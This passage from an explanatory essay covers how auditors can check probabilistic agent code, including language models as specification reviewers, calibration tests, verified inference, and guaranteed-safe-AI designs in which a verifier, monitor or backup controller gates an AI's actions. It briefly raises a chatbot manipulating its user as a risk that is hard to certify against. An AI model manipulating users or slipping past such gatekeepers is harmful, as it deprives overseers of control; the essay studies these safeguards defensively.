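Some of the trouble came from using English words as operators. Students misread the operator `after`, so the instructor renamed it `next_state`, which seems to have helped. This differs from the problem of misleading names in generated programs, because `after` had an exact meaning and behaved as documented.

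Familiar names can also affect how people reason. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work by Rick Vinter on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification mentioned things in the real world, they tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. An auditor reading task code needs the word "crash" to judge whether −2000 is a sensible utility, but the same word may lead her to assume that the rest of the program treats crashes as she would. She could read the program once with its names and once with the names scrambled.

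### Probabilistic programs and rewards

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study in which people read an agent's probabilistic code and predict what the agent will do. In *Domain-specific probabilistic programming with Multiverse Explorer*, Blackwell, Raymond and colleagues describe the closest experiment, which used a visual language for simulated cars. Each car's program is a timeline of what the car might observe and what it will then try to do, with thicker lines for more likely branches. The software simulates 1,000 runs and shows them together in an animation, with faint "ghost" cars for unlikely outcomes.

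In one task, nine people saw only the program's timeline and nine others saw only the animation, and both groups had to explain what would happen. Everyone in one group succeeded, but only four of nine in the other did. The paper contradicts itself about which group did better. The text gives the perfect score to the animation group, while the tables give it to the timeline group. The participants' comments fit the text better, since several people who had only the timeline found the task very hard, and one compared it to driving blindfolded. Because of the contradiction, this result can't count for or against reading the program.

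Some evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing an agent's goals. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers showed some participants how different kinds of reward contributed to a game-playing agent's choices. Only eight participants pointed out the agent's subtle bug, which the researchers called paranoia, and all eight had seen the rewards. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) cites a study in which simplified summaries of a reward function helped people understand it well with reasonable effort.

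These results support making goals visible, but the participants saw displays that researchers had prepared and didn't have to read reward code. The courier's utility table is about as simple as those displays, but most of its program is more complex.

### Language models as reviewers

If people are poor at checking specifications, language models might do it for them. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *claimcheck* on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement meant to express it. In one faulty pair, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal statement removed the last. Ordinary verification doesn't catch such errors, because it only proves that code meets the formal statement. All 182 faulty specifications for programs in the test came with code that passed verification.

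The researchers scored each reviewer by averaging the share of correct formal statements it approved and the share of faulty ones it rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the requirement and the formal statement together, scored 80 to 84 percent, depending on the formal language. A two-step method, in which one model translated the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement and a second model compared that translation with the requirement, raised this to between 88 and 93 percent. The strongest single model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91 to 95 percent on its own and gained little from a version of the two-step method.

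The translation works better if the translator isn't shown the statement's intended meaning. When the researchers showed the translator the requirement, the share of faulty statements rejected by the second model fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. This resembles the human tendency to approve. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in faulty probabilistic programs: models repaired far fewer errors when they were told that a program had passed its tests. Human auditors could copy the two-step method by having one person describe what the code does before learning what the owner wanted.

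A score of 90 percent may still mean a lot of wasted work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 specifications are faulty, and a reviewer correctly judges 90 percent of both the faulty and the sound ones. The reviewer catches 45 of the 50 faulty specifications but also rejects 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the rejections are wrong.

The test covered only short program contracts and mathematical statements, with no probabilities or agents. The models also had an easier task than the people in the grid games, because they only had to decide whether two statements meant the same thing, not work out everything a statement allows. A model could confirm that the courier's crash probability and utilities match the owner's instructions without working out which road the courier will take. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested language models as reviewers of probabilistic agent code.

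*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a check that relies less on a model's judgment. A model writes the same requirement separately in two very different formal languages, and a solver must prove the two versions equivalent before anyone accepts either. This should catch many mistakes caused by the wording of one language. But if the owner's request is ambiguous, both versions can contain the same misinterpretation.

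*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that the user always has to check the specification, because only she knows what she wanted. It therefore recommends specifications that look as much like ordinary language as possible. Such wording should help an owner notice a wrong number or a missing condition. It is less clear whether it would help her foresee the consequences, since participants in the first grid experiment did no better with English than with formulas.

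### DNA software in court

Courts have had to decide how much access outsiders need to probabilistic code. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix analyze DNA mixtures and report a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the data are if a suspect contributed to the mixture than if the suspect did not. These programs are not agents, since they have no utility function and take no actions.

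Access to source code has revealed behavior that outsiders didn't know about. In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to show the defense the code of a related program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Nathaniel Adams, a defense expert, found that the program sometimes left part of a DNA profile out of the calculation, which the laboratory had not disclosed. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code, which has about 170,000 lines. At ten lines an hour, one person would need more than eight working years to read it.

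William Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the results of two programs on one sample from a federal case. Both favored the hypothesis that the suspect had not contributed to the sample, but STRmix reported a likelihood ratio of 24 for it, while TrueAllele reported between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the difference to the programs' modeling assumptions, their thresholds for what counts as a signal, and their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, among other things. Such a gap can arise without a bug in either program, and someone who read only one of them might have found every assumption reasonable without realizing how much the result depended on it.

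### Running the program instead of reading it

Defenders of readable task code can accept nearly all of this and reply that an auditor shouldn't rely on reading, because she can run the program, change a number such as the courier's crash probability, and run it again. Participants in the grid games could not do that. Even those who had software to check their routes had to think of each route themselves.

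A probabilistic program also lets her start from the outcome she fears. She can condition the program on the courier crashing and infer what led to the crash. With exact inference, she gets the answer at once, even for very rare events. If she only watched the courier, she would have to watch about 360 million decisions to see one crash, because it takes the shortcut once in 3.6 million decisions and crashes on one such trip in a hundred. Conditioning only works if she knows which outcome to ask about and the program represents it.

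The experiment with the visual language for simulated cars offers some support for this approach. In its last task, participants had the whole tool and had to find a simulated run in which a yellow car crashed. Only 44 percent managed this without help, mostly because the search menu was confusing. Once they had such a run, all 18 participants could explain the crash and 17 could say how to prevent it. The experiment had no comparison group, so we don't know how many could have done this from the program alone.

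Two other studies did include a comparison. *A Live, Multiple-Representation Probabilistic Programming Environment For Novices* (2016) reports that 16 beginners described and debugged probabilistic programs faster and with fewer keystrokes when they had a live visual display than when they had only a text editor. In *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (2022), Taka, Stein and Williamson gave 26 people plots of a model's variables and asked how the variables were related. Half of them could select a range of one variable and watch the others change. This seemed to help most when the model's structure was unfamiliar. On one question, however, it made people more confident without making them more accurate, which would be a problem in an audit.

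The strongest reason for caution comes from a study of people who already knew probabilistic programming. In *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito (2025) gave 18 students, researchers and practitioners three short programs with planted faults, mostly in the sampler's settings or in how the model was written. One program was the hard-to-sample version of the model of coaching at eight schools. Participants could run and edit the programs, search the web and use any existing tool, and they had up to 30 minutes for each program.

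For their first program, participants had only these ordinary resources. Six people started with each program. They fixed an average of 67 percent of the faults in the simplest program and 6 percent in each of the other two, where five of the six people fixed nothing and the sixth fixed a third of the faults. For their remaining programs, participants also had a new debugger, which displays samples as they arrive, warns of likely problems and suggests repairs. With it, they fixed an average of 92 percent of the faults in the simplest program and 69 and 75 percent in the other two.

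Part of that improvement may be due to practice, since everyone worked without the debugger first. The debugger also had a warning designed for one of the planted faults. Still, a lack of opportunity to run the programs probably doesn't explain the low scores. On the harder programs, people started inference only two or three times on average without the debugger, compared with four to six times with it. Being able to run and change a program is an advantage over only reading it, but these experienced users made little use of that advantage until they had a tool that showed them where to look.

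## Checking the inference as well as the code

The debugger that helped experienced users worked by checking the sampler as it ran. Readable task code may support an audit if the auditor also has good ways to check the solver, and researchers have developed several. These range from tests on simulated data, which take the least effort, to proofs about an agent's next action, which take the most and hold however the agent reached its decision.

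### Testing an engine on invented data

An auditor usually can't compare a sampler's answer with the exact one, because engineers use samplers where an exact calculation would take too long. Simulation-based calibration gets around this by inventing problems whose answers she knows. Suppose the courier estimates the average delay on a road from records of past trips. She tests its inference engine in four steps:

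1. She draws an average delay from the program's prior, which is its distribution before it has any records.
2. She has the program simulate records of trips with that average delay.
3. She gives the engine the simulated records and collects nine independent draws from its posterior, the distribution that takes the records into account.
4. She counts how many of the nine draws are below the delay from step 1. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank.

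She repeats the four steps many times. If the engine is correct, all ten ranks, from smallest to largest, are equally common in the long run, because the delay from step 1 is itself a draw from the correct posterior for those records.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) contains a proof for any number of draws L. Let P be the posterior probability of a value below the true one. The rank is then r with probability

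L! / (r! (L − r)!) × P^r × (1 − P)^(L − r)

For a continuous quantity, P is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so averaging over P gives 1/(L + 1) for every r.

The ranks can also show what kind of error an engine makes. If the correct posterior is a bell curve and the engine's draws have half the correct spread, the true delay falls below all nine draws about 24 percent of the time and above all nine equally often. Checking only the engine's average would miss this error. *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) gives the same reason for using ranks, and reports that two very different samplers agreed in most cases.

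The check takes time mainly because it repeats the inference on many simulated cases. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) used 1,000 simulated cases with 500 posterior draws each, or half a million draws per check. If an engine took 14 seconds per case, the check would take about four hours.

The test averages over all the data the program might produce, so an engine can pass it and still fail on one particular input. With 1,000 rounds, each of the ten ranks should come up about 100 times, give or take nine or ten. An engine that fails on 1 percent of data sets would change the rank in only about ten rounds, which would be hard to notice. If the courier hears a report of high water on one morning in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 rounds include no such morning.

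An engine can pass the test even if it ignores its data. Suppose the courier with the frost lamp works where ice occurs on 1 percent of days instead of 5. Without a lamp reading, the shortcut is worth 5.98, more than the safe road. When the lamp is lit, the probability of ice rises to 7.5 percent and the shortcut is worth −20. An engine that ignored the lamp would report 1 percent every morning, so the courier would prefer the shortcut even with the lamp lit. The engine would still pass if the auditor breaks ties at random, because a draw from the prior is equally likely to take any rank among other draws from the prior.

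She could catch this error by looking separately at the mornings when the lamp is lit. In 1,000 simulated mornings, the lamp would be lit on about 107, and about eight of those would be icy, while the engine's answer implies one. But she has to think of grouping the mornings that way, and a larger agent has far too many possible inputs to group them all.

The test also covers only the courier's beliefs. Step 2 requires the program to simulate data, and line 13 of the courier program, `factor(alpha * eu)`, doesn't describe any data. The nested-inference bias that misled the gambling agent arises in this kind of line.

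In its usual form, the test can't reveal a wrong crash risk either, because the program being tested also produces the data. Researchers can change that by using data from another source. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) describes simulating data from one model, fitting another, and using the unevenness of the ranks to measure how much the mismatch matters. In one task in *Flow Matching Calibration*, neural networks trained only on simulations gave uneven ranks on separate calibration data. The other methods came close to even ranks when they had 1,000 calibration examples. An auditor can do the same for the courier only if she has cases where she knows the true delay.

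### Putting the sampler in readable code

A failed calibration test shows that something is wrong with the sampler but not how to fix it. Fixing the sampler is easier if an engineer has written its moves as code.

In the example of the closed shortcut, a standard Markov chain switches between a flood and a fallen tree only about once in 4,000 steps. An engineer can give the chain a move that exchanges the two explanations:

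```
var swapCauses = function(today) {
  return { flood: today.tree, tree: today.flood };
};
```

Systems such as Gen let programmers write moves like this alongside the model, which is called programmable inference. The system uses the model's probabilities to calculate how often to accept each move. Floods and fallen trees are equally probable here, so it accepts every swap. If half the steps are swaps, a chain of 100 steps changes its explanation about 50 times. If floods were four times as common as fallen trees, the system would accept every swap from a tree to a flood but only one in four in the other direction, and the chain would spend about 80 percent of its time on floods. Because the acceptance rule keeps the answer correct, the engineer's move affects how fast the chain reaches that answer, not what it is.

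An auditor who reads `swapCauses` can see that the engineer anticipated this particular trap, but she also has more code to read.

Some mistakes in a sampler make its answer wrong however long it runs. For example, if the model allows any positive delay but the sampler proposes only delays of less than an hour, it will never produce a longer one. In 2020, Alexander Lew and colleagues published a type system that rejects such combinations before the program runs, much as an ordinary programming language might reject multiplying a number by a word. It compares the random choices in the model with those in the sampler, including the range of values each can take.

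A type system of this kind can't guarantee that a permitted sampler works well in practice. A sampler that simulates a crash once in a billion trips covers every possible outcome and would pass, but a courier that used it to simulate 30 trips would almost certainly see no crash. Proofs about samplers have a similar limit. The language that mixes exact solving with sampling has an inference algorithm that is proved sound, according to its abstract at SPLASH (2025), a programming conference. For a sampler, soundness concerns the answer it approaches as the number of draws grows, but an agent has to act after a limited number of draws.

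Faster software helps with that. GenJAX, a recent system by Becker, Huot and colleagues, runs programmable inference on array hardware, which can carry out the same operation on many draws at once. An engineer might then be able to run 1,000 simulated trips instead of 30.

### Exact answers for restricted programs

The auditor doesn't have to worry about samples if the engine can compute the exact answer. Brute-force enumeration quickly becomes impractical as programs grow, but many programs have a structure that lets the engine skip most of the work.

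Suppose 50 causes could close the shortcut, each with a probability of 0.001. An engine can go through the causes one at a time, tracking only the probability that none of those checked so far has occurred, instead of enumerating every combination. After 50 multiplications, that probability is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1 percent. The sign therefore appears on 4.9 percent of days, and on those days the probability of a flood is 0.001/0.0488, or about 2 percent.

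*Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* presents Dice, a language that finds structure of this kind automatically, and reports exact inference on programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables. Dice handles only discrete quantities, though, and the paper acknowledges that inference is fundamentally hard and that no one method suits every program. If every variable interacts with most of the others, there may be no structure to exploit.

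The agent-modeling language memo uses brute force more efficiently, by computing whole tables in parallel. Its package page, *memo lang*, says that a POMDP solver takes 15 lines of memo and runs as fast as a hand-optimized 200-line solver. This should appeal to an auditor, because the planner itself becomes short, readable code. The documentation gives the million shortest programs that might explain something as an example of a set memo can handle, and it recommends Gen for anyone who needs a more sophisticated sampler.

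The compiler's rules, which Chandra and colleagues call "principles of agency", forbid clairvoyant agents. They also forbid agents that directly control one another's behavior, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*. The auditor no longer has to look for these errors herself, but a program that passes can still contain a wrong crash risk.

Hidden states make the tables too large. If memo stores a courier's belief about ice to the nearest percentage point, there are 101 possible beliefs. With two hidden yes-or-no conditions, such as ice and flooding, the belief has four probabilities that add up to 100 percent, and there are 176,851 ways to choose them. With three conditions there are about 26 billion. Parallel hardware shortens the computation but doesn't change how fast the number of possible beliefs grows.

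A coarser table is smaller, but the rounding can change the action. When the frost lamp stays dark, the probability of ice is 1.16 percent and the courier should narrowly prefer the shortcut. Rounding to the nearest percentage point gives 1 percent, and the courier still takes the shortcut. Rounding to the nearest two points gives 2 percent, which makes the shortcut worth only 1.96, so the courier takes the safe road. The auditor can at least see in the code how coarse the rounding is and rerun the program with a finer table.

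### Ranges that must contain the answer

When exact inference takes too long, an engine may still be able to prove that the answer lies within a certain range. Suppose it has examined executions of the original courier program with a total probability of 1 − ε, and these contribute S to the expected utility of the shortcut. Every execution it hasn't examined has a utility between −2000 and 10, so the expected utility must lie between

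S − 2000ε and S + 10ε

If the engine has examined only the crash, S is −20 and ε is 0.99. The upper limit is −10.1, so the safe road must be better. If it has examined only the early delivery, S is 9.9 and ε is 0.01. The range then runs from −10.1 to 10, and the auditor can see that this is too wide to show which road is better. A courier whose 30 simulated trips contain no crash would estimate the value of the shortcut at 10, and she couldn't tell from the estimate that it left out the crash.

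Proving that a risky action is better takes more work. With the lamp dark, the shortcut beats the safe road by only 0.35. To prove this, the engine has to examine executions covering all but about 0.017 percent of the probability, since any execution it leaves out might end in a crash.

Raven Beutner, Luke Ong and Fabian Zaiser published a method in 2022 that computes guaranteed ranges for programs in very general languages. For continuous quantities, the engine can split the possible values into intervals and find limits on the weight within each. The number of combinations again grows quickly. Eight quantities with ten intervals each give 100 million combinations to examine, and using fewer, wider intervals may make the range too wide to decide anything.

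These guarantees depend on the software that computes them, which may have bugs. A verified compiler removes one source of error. ProbCompCert translates a subset of Stan, and its developers proved several of the translation steps correct with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the process, they found an error in Stan's reference manual. Proofs like these can establish that the machine computes the weights that the program defines, but not that a Markov chain using those weights has run long enough, and they don't cover anything the developers left unverified.

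### Certifying the action

An auditor who can check the resulting action may not need to check the reasoning behind it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

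For the courier, the world model could be lines 3 to 6 of the program. The owner might limit the crash probability of any trip to 0.25 percent, about the point where the shortcut stops being worthwhile. The verifier calculates a crash probability of 1 percent for the shortcut and 0 for the safe road. A planner that simulates 30 trips still proposes the shortcut on 74 percent of mornings, but the verifier rejects it every time and the courier takes the safe road instead.

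The proof that the safe road meets the limit uses no facts about the planner, so it holds even if the planner drew unrepresentative samples, ran with the wrong exploration constant, or was a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that such a guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system was produced or whether anyone can interpret it.

Checking can also take much less computation than planning. A courier with 20 addresses has about 60 quadrillion possible rounds. To certify that a proposed round is under 40 kilometers, a verifier only has to add up 20 distances. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program for checking formal proofs can be a few hundred lines long, so people could inspect the program and rely on it to check a long proof. Certifying that the courier has no shorter round would be far harder. The method is best suited to limits that an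 action must meet, and it does not show whether the agent does its job well.

For a plan with many steps, the certificate can be a score for every state. Suppose a road has five icy bends, each with a 0.04 percent chance of a crash. A crash gets a score of 1, and a van with k bends still ahead of it gets 0.0004k. The verifier then checks that the expected score never rises from one bend to the next:

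0.0004 × 1 + 0.9996 × 0.0004(k − 1) ≤ 0.0004k

If the score never rises on average and is 1 after every crash, the probability of a crash can't be higher than the score at the start, which is 0.2 percent. This bound covers the whole trip, whereas the shields for POMCP limited the risk of one decision at a time. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. *Funded projects*, a list from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes a University of Birmingham team developing supermartingale certificates for specifications in temporal logic.

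However, a certificate is only as reliable as the world model. A verifier that used the crash risk from insurance claims, 0.1 percent instead of the true 0.4, would correctly prove that the shortcut met the 0.25 percent limit in its model, even though the true risk was above the limit. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000.

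Another way to allow for errors is to give the model a range of values and require the proof to hold for all of them. If the crash risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the verifier has to use 0.5 and reject the shortcut. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior similarly, by using a set of things people might do instead of a single prediction.

### Whether useful guarantees are possible

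Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model and the specification for the systems that matter most. For instance, nobody knows how to model human psychology mathematically well enough for a verifier to certify that a chatbot won't manipulate its user. Critics also complain that advocates cite the danger of powerful general AI to argue that guarantees are needed, then use closed, well-understood systems to argue that they are feasible.

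Wide ranges don't solve this problem by themselves. If the courier's model allowed any crash risk from 0 to 1 on every road, the range would contain the true risk, but the verifier would have to reject the safe road too. Critics expect that for complex systems, models cautious enough to be reliable will be too vague for the verifier to approve anything useful. Supporters also propose monitoring the system after deployment, which critics argue would be unnecessary if developers believed in their guarantee.

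Supporters reply that a model can leave most things undetermined as long as it limits the quantities in the specification. An engineer may be able to prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. Supporters concede that natural language is too open-ended for this approach and recommend it for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. In case the model is wrong, the monitor checks for anything the model ruled out, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the monitor detects it. The verifier then only has to prove, a few steps at a time, that the backup could still bring the system to safety.

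That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about monitoring, since no proof can establish that a model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They further argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because a network could predict the world well without anyone being able to extract a model that a verifier can use.

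The two sides disagree less about delivery vans than about chatbots. A van has a short list of possible outcomes, drives on roads with accident records, and has a safe action to fall back on. Someone still has to decide what risk of a crash is acceptable, which the verifier can't do.

### The British program

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* may be the largest practical test of these ideas. The £59 million program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

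The program has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that he had dropped the plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or operations, and made cybersecurity the main application.

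Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from specialized AI to open-source tools that groups of AI agents can use to build and check formal models. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure.

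Software is an easier place to start because engineers can model it much more exactly than a road. Ammann cites an earlier American program in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has grown too quickly for large systems, but she expects AI to change this.

The change of direction leaves the dispute over physical systems largely unsettled. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method, but it also means fewer of the demonstrations that critics asked for. The project closest to the courier's problem is about pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and is working with companies to build and test applications.

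Ammann also says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The program is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She adds that anyone who receives a proof from someone else needs good reason to believe it is about the system actually in use.

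### A neural network that weighs explicit theories

Engineers can write a courier's world model by hand, but a model of a hospital or an economy would probably have to come from machine learning. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one approach, which is to train a neural network to propose explicit theories, possibly written as probabilistic programs, and to estimate each theory's probability given the data. Yoshua Bengio, one of those colleagues, made this approach central to Scientist AI, which he and others proposed in 2025. Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions about probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could also estimate the risk of actions another AI agent proposes and block those that are too dangerous.

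The network approximates an inference that would take far too long to do exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect its estimates to converge on the correct posterior as the network gets larger or is trained longer. Developers could keep training it while the system is in use, or estimate the remaining error by sampling.

An auditor who knows only that inference will eventually converge can't tell how large the error is now. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and put such inference at level 6. They say strong guarantees require at least level 8, where a formula gives how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked after a given amount of computation.

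Suppose a network proposes two theories, one putting the shortcut's crash risk at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. The two were equally plausible before anyone collected data, and the records show one crash in 200 trips. The network gives the first theory a probability of 10 percent, which makes the average risk 0.19 percent, low enough for the courier to take the shortcut. But an auditor can read both theories and calculate how well each fits the records. One crash in 200 trips has a probability of 27.1 percent under the first theory and 16.4 percent under the second, so the first theory should have a probability of 62 percent. That raises the average risk to 0.66 percent, high enough that the courier should take the safe road.

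Explicit theories help the auditor because she can correct the weights the network gives them without understanding the network. But they don't show her which theories the network failed to propose. Perhaps crashes happen only on ice, and the 200 trips were mostly in summer. The ice theory may be missing because it fits the data badly or because the network never learned to look for it, and the reason lies in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favoring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. This would make the proposed theories easier to read, but it wouldn't show the auditor what the network had overlooked.

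### Auditing the courier

The sixteen-line courier needs very little of this machinery, because the auditor can simply insist on exact enumeration.

The methods are more useful for a courier whose solver has to approximate. Suppose the courier with the frost lamp, with ice on 5 percent of days, calculates the probability of ice correctly but then chooses its road from 30 simulated trips. A calibration test of its beliefs, grouped by lamp reading, would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the choice of road. When the lamp is lit, the crash risk on the shortcut is 5.9 percent, but there is a 16 percent chance that none of the 30 simulated trips ends in a crash and the courier takes the shortcut anyway.

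Now the owner adds a verifier that calculates the crash risk exactly and blocks any road above 0.25 percent. It blocks the shortcut whenever the lamp is lit. When the lamp is dark, the risk is 0.23 percent, so the verifier allows the shortcut.

| Courier | How often it crashes |
|---|---|
| 30 simulated trips, no verifier | 1 in 318 mornings |
| 30 simulated trips, with verifier | 1 in 536 mornings |
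| Exact choice of the better road | 1 in 500 mornings |

The verified courier crashes slightly less often than the exact one because, on 7 percent of dark-lamp mornings, a simulated crash leads it to avoid a shortcut that it should have taken. Each of these mistakes lowers the owner's expected utility by only 0.35. The sampler is as unreliable as before, but its errors now slow the courier a little instead of making it dangerous.

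This result depends on the lamp working as described. If the auditor knows only that it lights up on between 75 and 85 percent of icy days, the verifier must use 75 percent. The crash risk on a dark-lamp morning could then be as high as 0.29 percent, so the verifier blocks the shortcut every day. If the lamp's true rate is 80 percent, blocking the shortcut every day lowers the owner's expected utility by about 0.3 per morning. She can avoid this loss by testing the lamp more thoroughly or by accepting a higher limit.

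The courier should also log which road its planner proposed and how the verifier responded. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether the courier took the safe road because the planner chose it or because the verifier overruled the planner.
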